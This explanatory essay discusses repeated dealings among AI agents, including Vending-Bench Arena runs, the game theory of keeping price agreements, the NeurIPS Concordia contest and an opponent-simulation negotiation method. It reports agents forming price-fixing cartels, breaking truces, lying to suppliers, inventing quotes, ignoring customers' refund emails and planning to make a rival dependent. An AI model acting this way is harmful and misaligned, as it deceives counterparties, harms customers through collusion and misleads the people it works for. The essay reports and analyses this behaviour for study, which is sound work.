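In the MIT competition, an agent that insulted or deceived an opponent never met that opponent again. When the same agents keep meeting, each can reward or punish what the others did earlier, so reputation becomes valuable. Agents can also make threats and promises about their later behavior, although often nobody can enforce them.

Repeated meetings can help a buyer and a supplier trust each other, but they can also help competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

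### A year of competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It bargains with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

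In July 2026, the company set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against each other. The agents knew their rivals were AI but not which models, because each used a human name. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance against rivals as $11,182, but TechFeed identifies that figure as Opus 5's average over five runs without competitors.

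Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement from this round. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

### When it pays to keep a price agreement

Suppose customers buy 100 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest seller, splitting their purchases equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each bottle earns a profit of 65 cents. Three sellers who keep the agreement share $65 a day, or about $21.70 each. If one of them charges $2.14, it makes all 100 sales and earns $64.

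Cheating therefore earns almost three times as much on the first day. The other two can then cut their own prices, until everyone sells at about $1.50 and nobody makes a profit. This example assumes that a single act of cheating ends the agreement for good in this way.

The choice now depends on how much the seller cares about later profits. Let δ be the weight it gives to a dollar earned tomorrow, compared with $1 for a dollar earned today. A dollar earned the day after tomorrow has a weight of δ², and so on. Keeping the agreement is worth

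21.67 + 21.67δ + 21.67δ² + … = 21.67 / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth 64. Keeping it is at least as good if 21.67 / (1 − δ) ≥ 64, which means that δ must be at least 0.66.

The same reasoning works for any number of sellers. If *n* sellers share a daily profit of M, each earns M/*n* by keeping the agreement, while a cheat earns almost the whole of M once. The agreement holds if (M/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, or

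δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

An agreement between two sellers can last only if each values the next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. The threshold rises to two-thirds for three sellers and nine-tenths for ten. Agreements among many sellers are harder to sustain because each one's share is smaller compared with what it could take by cheating.

A low weight can reflect impatience or doubt about the future. A seller who thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the market will open tomorrow should cheat, even if it is perfectly patient.

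In Vending-Bench Arena, only the final balance counts, so a dollar earned in January is worth no more than one earned in October, and the discount factor δ is close to 1. By this calculation, which assumes that rivals notice cheating by the next day and never forgive it, the three agents should have kept to $2.15 for most of the year. If rivals take *k* days to notice, δᵏ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sellers. With three sellers and a week's delay, the minimum δ rises from about 0.67 to 0.94.

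Forgiveness also makes cheating more attractive. If the rivals start a price war but agree to a new truce after one day, the cheat earns $64 over the day of cheating and the day of the price war, compared with $43 for keeping the agreement. If the price war lasts two days, the cheat still earns $64, but would have earned $65 by keeping the agreement for all three days. A patient seller therefore has a reason to cheat again if the price war lasts less than two days.

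A known last day causes a different problem. Sellers have no future profit to protect on that day, so each does better by undercutting the others. If they all expect the agreement to collapse on the last day, they have nothing more to lose by cheating the day before, so they should cheat on that day too. The same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The argument holds only if every seller is sure that the others will reason this way. A seller that expects its rivals to cooperate until the final week does better by cooperating until shortly before then. Axelrod avoided the problem in his second tournament by not telling entrants how long the matches would last.

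The agents' goal may have mattered even more. According to TechRepublic, Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the other models. Sellers who all keep the agreement finish tied. A seller that cheats for a day gets $64 ahead and stays ahead if nobody makes a profit afterwards. So an agent that cares only about finishing first should cheat whatever the value of δ. The broken agreements in the Arena are weaker evidence of how agents would behave if their principals simply wanted a good profit.

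Customers would have been worse off if the sellers had been more trustworthy and kept such an agreement, because customers pay $65 a day more at $2.15 than they would at cost.

### Truces, cartels and threats

TechRepublic reports that across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are not adjusted for how many truces each agent made, and an agent that makes more has more to break. Opus 5 also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors or dividing up the products. When sellers divide up products, they can spot cheating as soon as a rival stocks something it agreed not to sell.

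Opus 5 broke many truces and refused refunds, but it did not win the round. It spent $8.54 on refunds across six runs, while Sol spent $655, or about $109 per run, which was small next to Sol's final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty.

The agents could report misconduct to the simulated management, but they always received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Only rivals were therefore likely to punish a broken agreement. In a real market, customers could also stop buying and a court could impose a fine.

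An agent that expects to meet the others again can also threaten them, but the threat has to be believable. A seller that starts a price war loses its own profit of $21.70 a day as well as reducing its rivals' profits, so the rivals may doubt that it will carry out the threat. It might still do so to build a reputation that protects it later.

Cutting off a rival's supplies can cost much less than a price war. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. A supplier that stops selling to a rival loses those sales but may gain the rival's customers, so its threat to stop is more believable than a threat to start a price war.

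Collusion had appeared in earlier rounds too. Futurism covered a price-fixing cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 formed in the Arena in February 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. The company found no cases of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in those models, and Opus 4.8 also made less money than they did.

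In another of the company's Arena tests, by contrast, the model that behaved better overall made more money. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited real prices and refunded every customer, although it joined price cartels. It earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented quotes when it bargained with suppliers and paid no refunds. In both comparisons the models differ in business skill as well as conduct, so neither shows how much misconduct earns. A better test would run the same model with and without a rule against collusion.

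Andon Labs found that Fable 5 went back to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. It lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competing distributor. In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5 in July that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The Arena results do not necessarily contradict this, since Zaman and colleagues found that how much a model manipulates in one task is a poor predictor of how much it manipulates in another. But the results show that a low average rate offers little reassurance to a company that wants its agent to keep agreements with competitors' or suppliers' agents.

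### The Concordia contest

The Arena gave agents reasons to break their agreements. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers when cooperation benefited them. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

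All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Entrants wrote the software around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions it had to answer before acting. Concordia, the simulation software, used another language model as a "game master" that described each situation and decided what happened next. There were five kinds of scenario:

- In haggling, two to four fruit merchants negotiated prices over several rounds.
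- In state formation, the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support.
- In labour action, workers decided over several days whether to strike, which raised wages only if enough of them joined.
- In the reality show, contestants talked and then played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- In pub coordination, friends with different favourites tried to meet at the same pub, which might turn out to be closed.

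Entrants practised on public versions of these scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new ones, with characters the entrants had not seen. In some, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group, and in others the agent was a lone newcomer. A few scenarios included uncooperative characters, so an agent that trusted everyone could lose out.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in a scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" the organisers used for comparison. Several entrants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so these entrants may have fitted their designs too closely to familiar partners and settings.

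The five highest-rated entries and the rational agent then played each other. The winner, taehun_cgcal, was designed to look for common ground among the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. MegaMind, which had led the first stage, came last by Elo rating, a measure based on which agent does better in each pairing. MegaMind chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents.

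MegaMind's fall was smaller than it sounds. It led taehun_cgcal by 24 Elo points in the first stage, which on the standard scale means it would do better in about 53 per cent of their meetings. In the final it was 128 points behind, which implies about 32 per cent. Under three other ranking methods it came fourth of six, while taehun_cgcal still came first. The result shows that success against the organisers' characters did not guarantee success against other entrants, but one final cannot show whether looking for common ground is generally better than countering opponents.

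Agents scored lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues estimate that each of these demands reduced the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These estimates are hard to separate because only two scenarios, haggling and state formation, were labelled "negotiation", and both differed from the others in many ways.

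The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which matters in repeated dealings because an agreement that depends on retaliation fails if nobody retaliates. Entrants also complained that their agents said one thing and did another, which makes it hard for even an agent that means to cooperate to build a reputation.

One haggling transcript shows how basic the mistakes could be. A merchant told a buyer she had paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, offered them at one and a half, and then lowered the price to one and a quarter. If her claim was true, she was selling at a loss. The language model that summarised the negotiation praised her adaptability. Newer models would probably avoid many such errors, and the contest's results are weak evidence of how well those models cooperate.

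### Learning from earlier negotiations

Agents that meet the same opponent many times could also learn how it bargains. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models do this unaided. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiated the sale of an item 20 times, with a record of all their earlier negotiations. The seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so the surplus was always 20.

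The researchers gave the agents seven bargaining styles, including cunning, desperate, fair and Tit for Tat, and tried all 49 pairings. No style was best against every opponent. In most pairings, an agent gained about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The researchers interpret this as a failure to adapt, but both agents had the same opportunity to learn, and two agents that improve equally will keep getting the same shares of a fixed surplus.

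Liu and colleagues then built an agent based on fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which a player tallies its opponent's past moves and chooses the best response to them. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 63 has seen a seller accept offers of 50 three times in ten and offers of 55 nine times in ten. The expected gain is 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 from offering 50 and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from offering 55, so the buyer should offer 55. If the seller later starts accepting 50 six times in ten, the expected gain from that offer rises to 7.8 and the buyer should switch to it.

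A simple tally does not work for conversations because agents rarely send exactly the same message twice, so the researchers replaced it with a language model that imitates the opponent.

1. It reviews the earlier negotiations, thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
2. The imitating model reads the same history and plays the opponent, so that the agent can simulate the rest of the negotiation after each message.
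3. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

If the model imitating the opponent is unsure how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to assume the response that most favours the agent. This makes the agent more willing to try new demands, and if the opponent refuses one, the imitating model has better information for next time.

Most opponents were ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that kept the full history. The agent also faced opponents that used three published learning methods, and sellers whose costs changed before every negotiation. It improved more than the alternatives did against the ordinary opponents, and it outperformed the opponents that used the published learning methods. As the history grew, the imitating model became better at picking the message that would work best against the real opponent.

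The researchers repeated the main test with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in two roles in the sale and two in a barter game. The method produced the largest average improvement in 11 of these 12 cases, but some of its leads were tiny, and each result is an average of only ten runs. When Qwen3 was the seller, asking a model to choose the best of several messages, without simulating anything, achieved 98 per cent of the full method's improvement. When Llama 3.3 was the buyer, that simpler approach did slightly worse than no help, while the full method did better. Letting a model reason for longer lowered its average result in four of eight cases.

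In the barter game, each agent held 25 units of a good it valued at 0.5 each and 5 units of a good it valued at 2.5 each. The other agent valued the two goods the opposite way, so each would gain 50 if they swapped all 25 units of their less valued goods. Their combined total was highest when both used the method, so better predictions helped them find good trades as well as claim more for themselves.

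The method has a weakness when agents have to keep promises. It simulates each message only to the end of the current negotiation, so it doesn't account for how the opponent might respond in the next one. If an agent set vending-machine prices this way and its rivals had charged $2.15 every day, its best response to that record would be $2.14. To account for the consequences of cheating, it would have to simulate the days after its rivals found out.

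Fictitious play with suitable random variation in its choices has a mathematical guarantee that a player's average result will approach that of the best single strategy it could have used throughout. The shortfall halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. But this comparison takes the opponent's moves as given, so it leaves out the profits the player might have earned if it had never provoked a price war.
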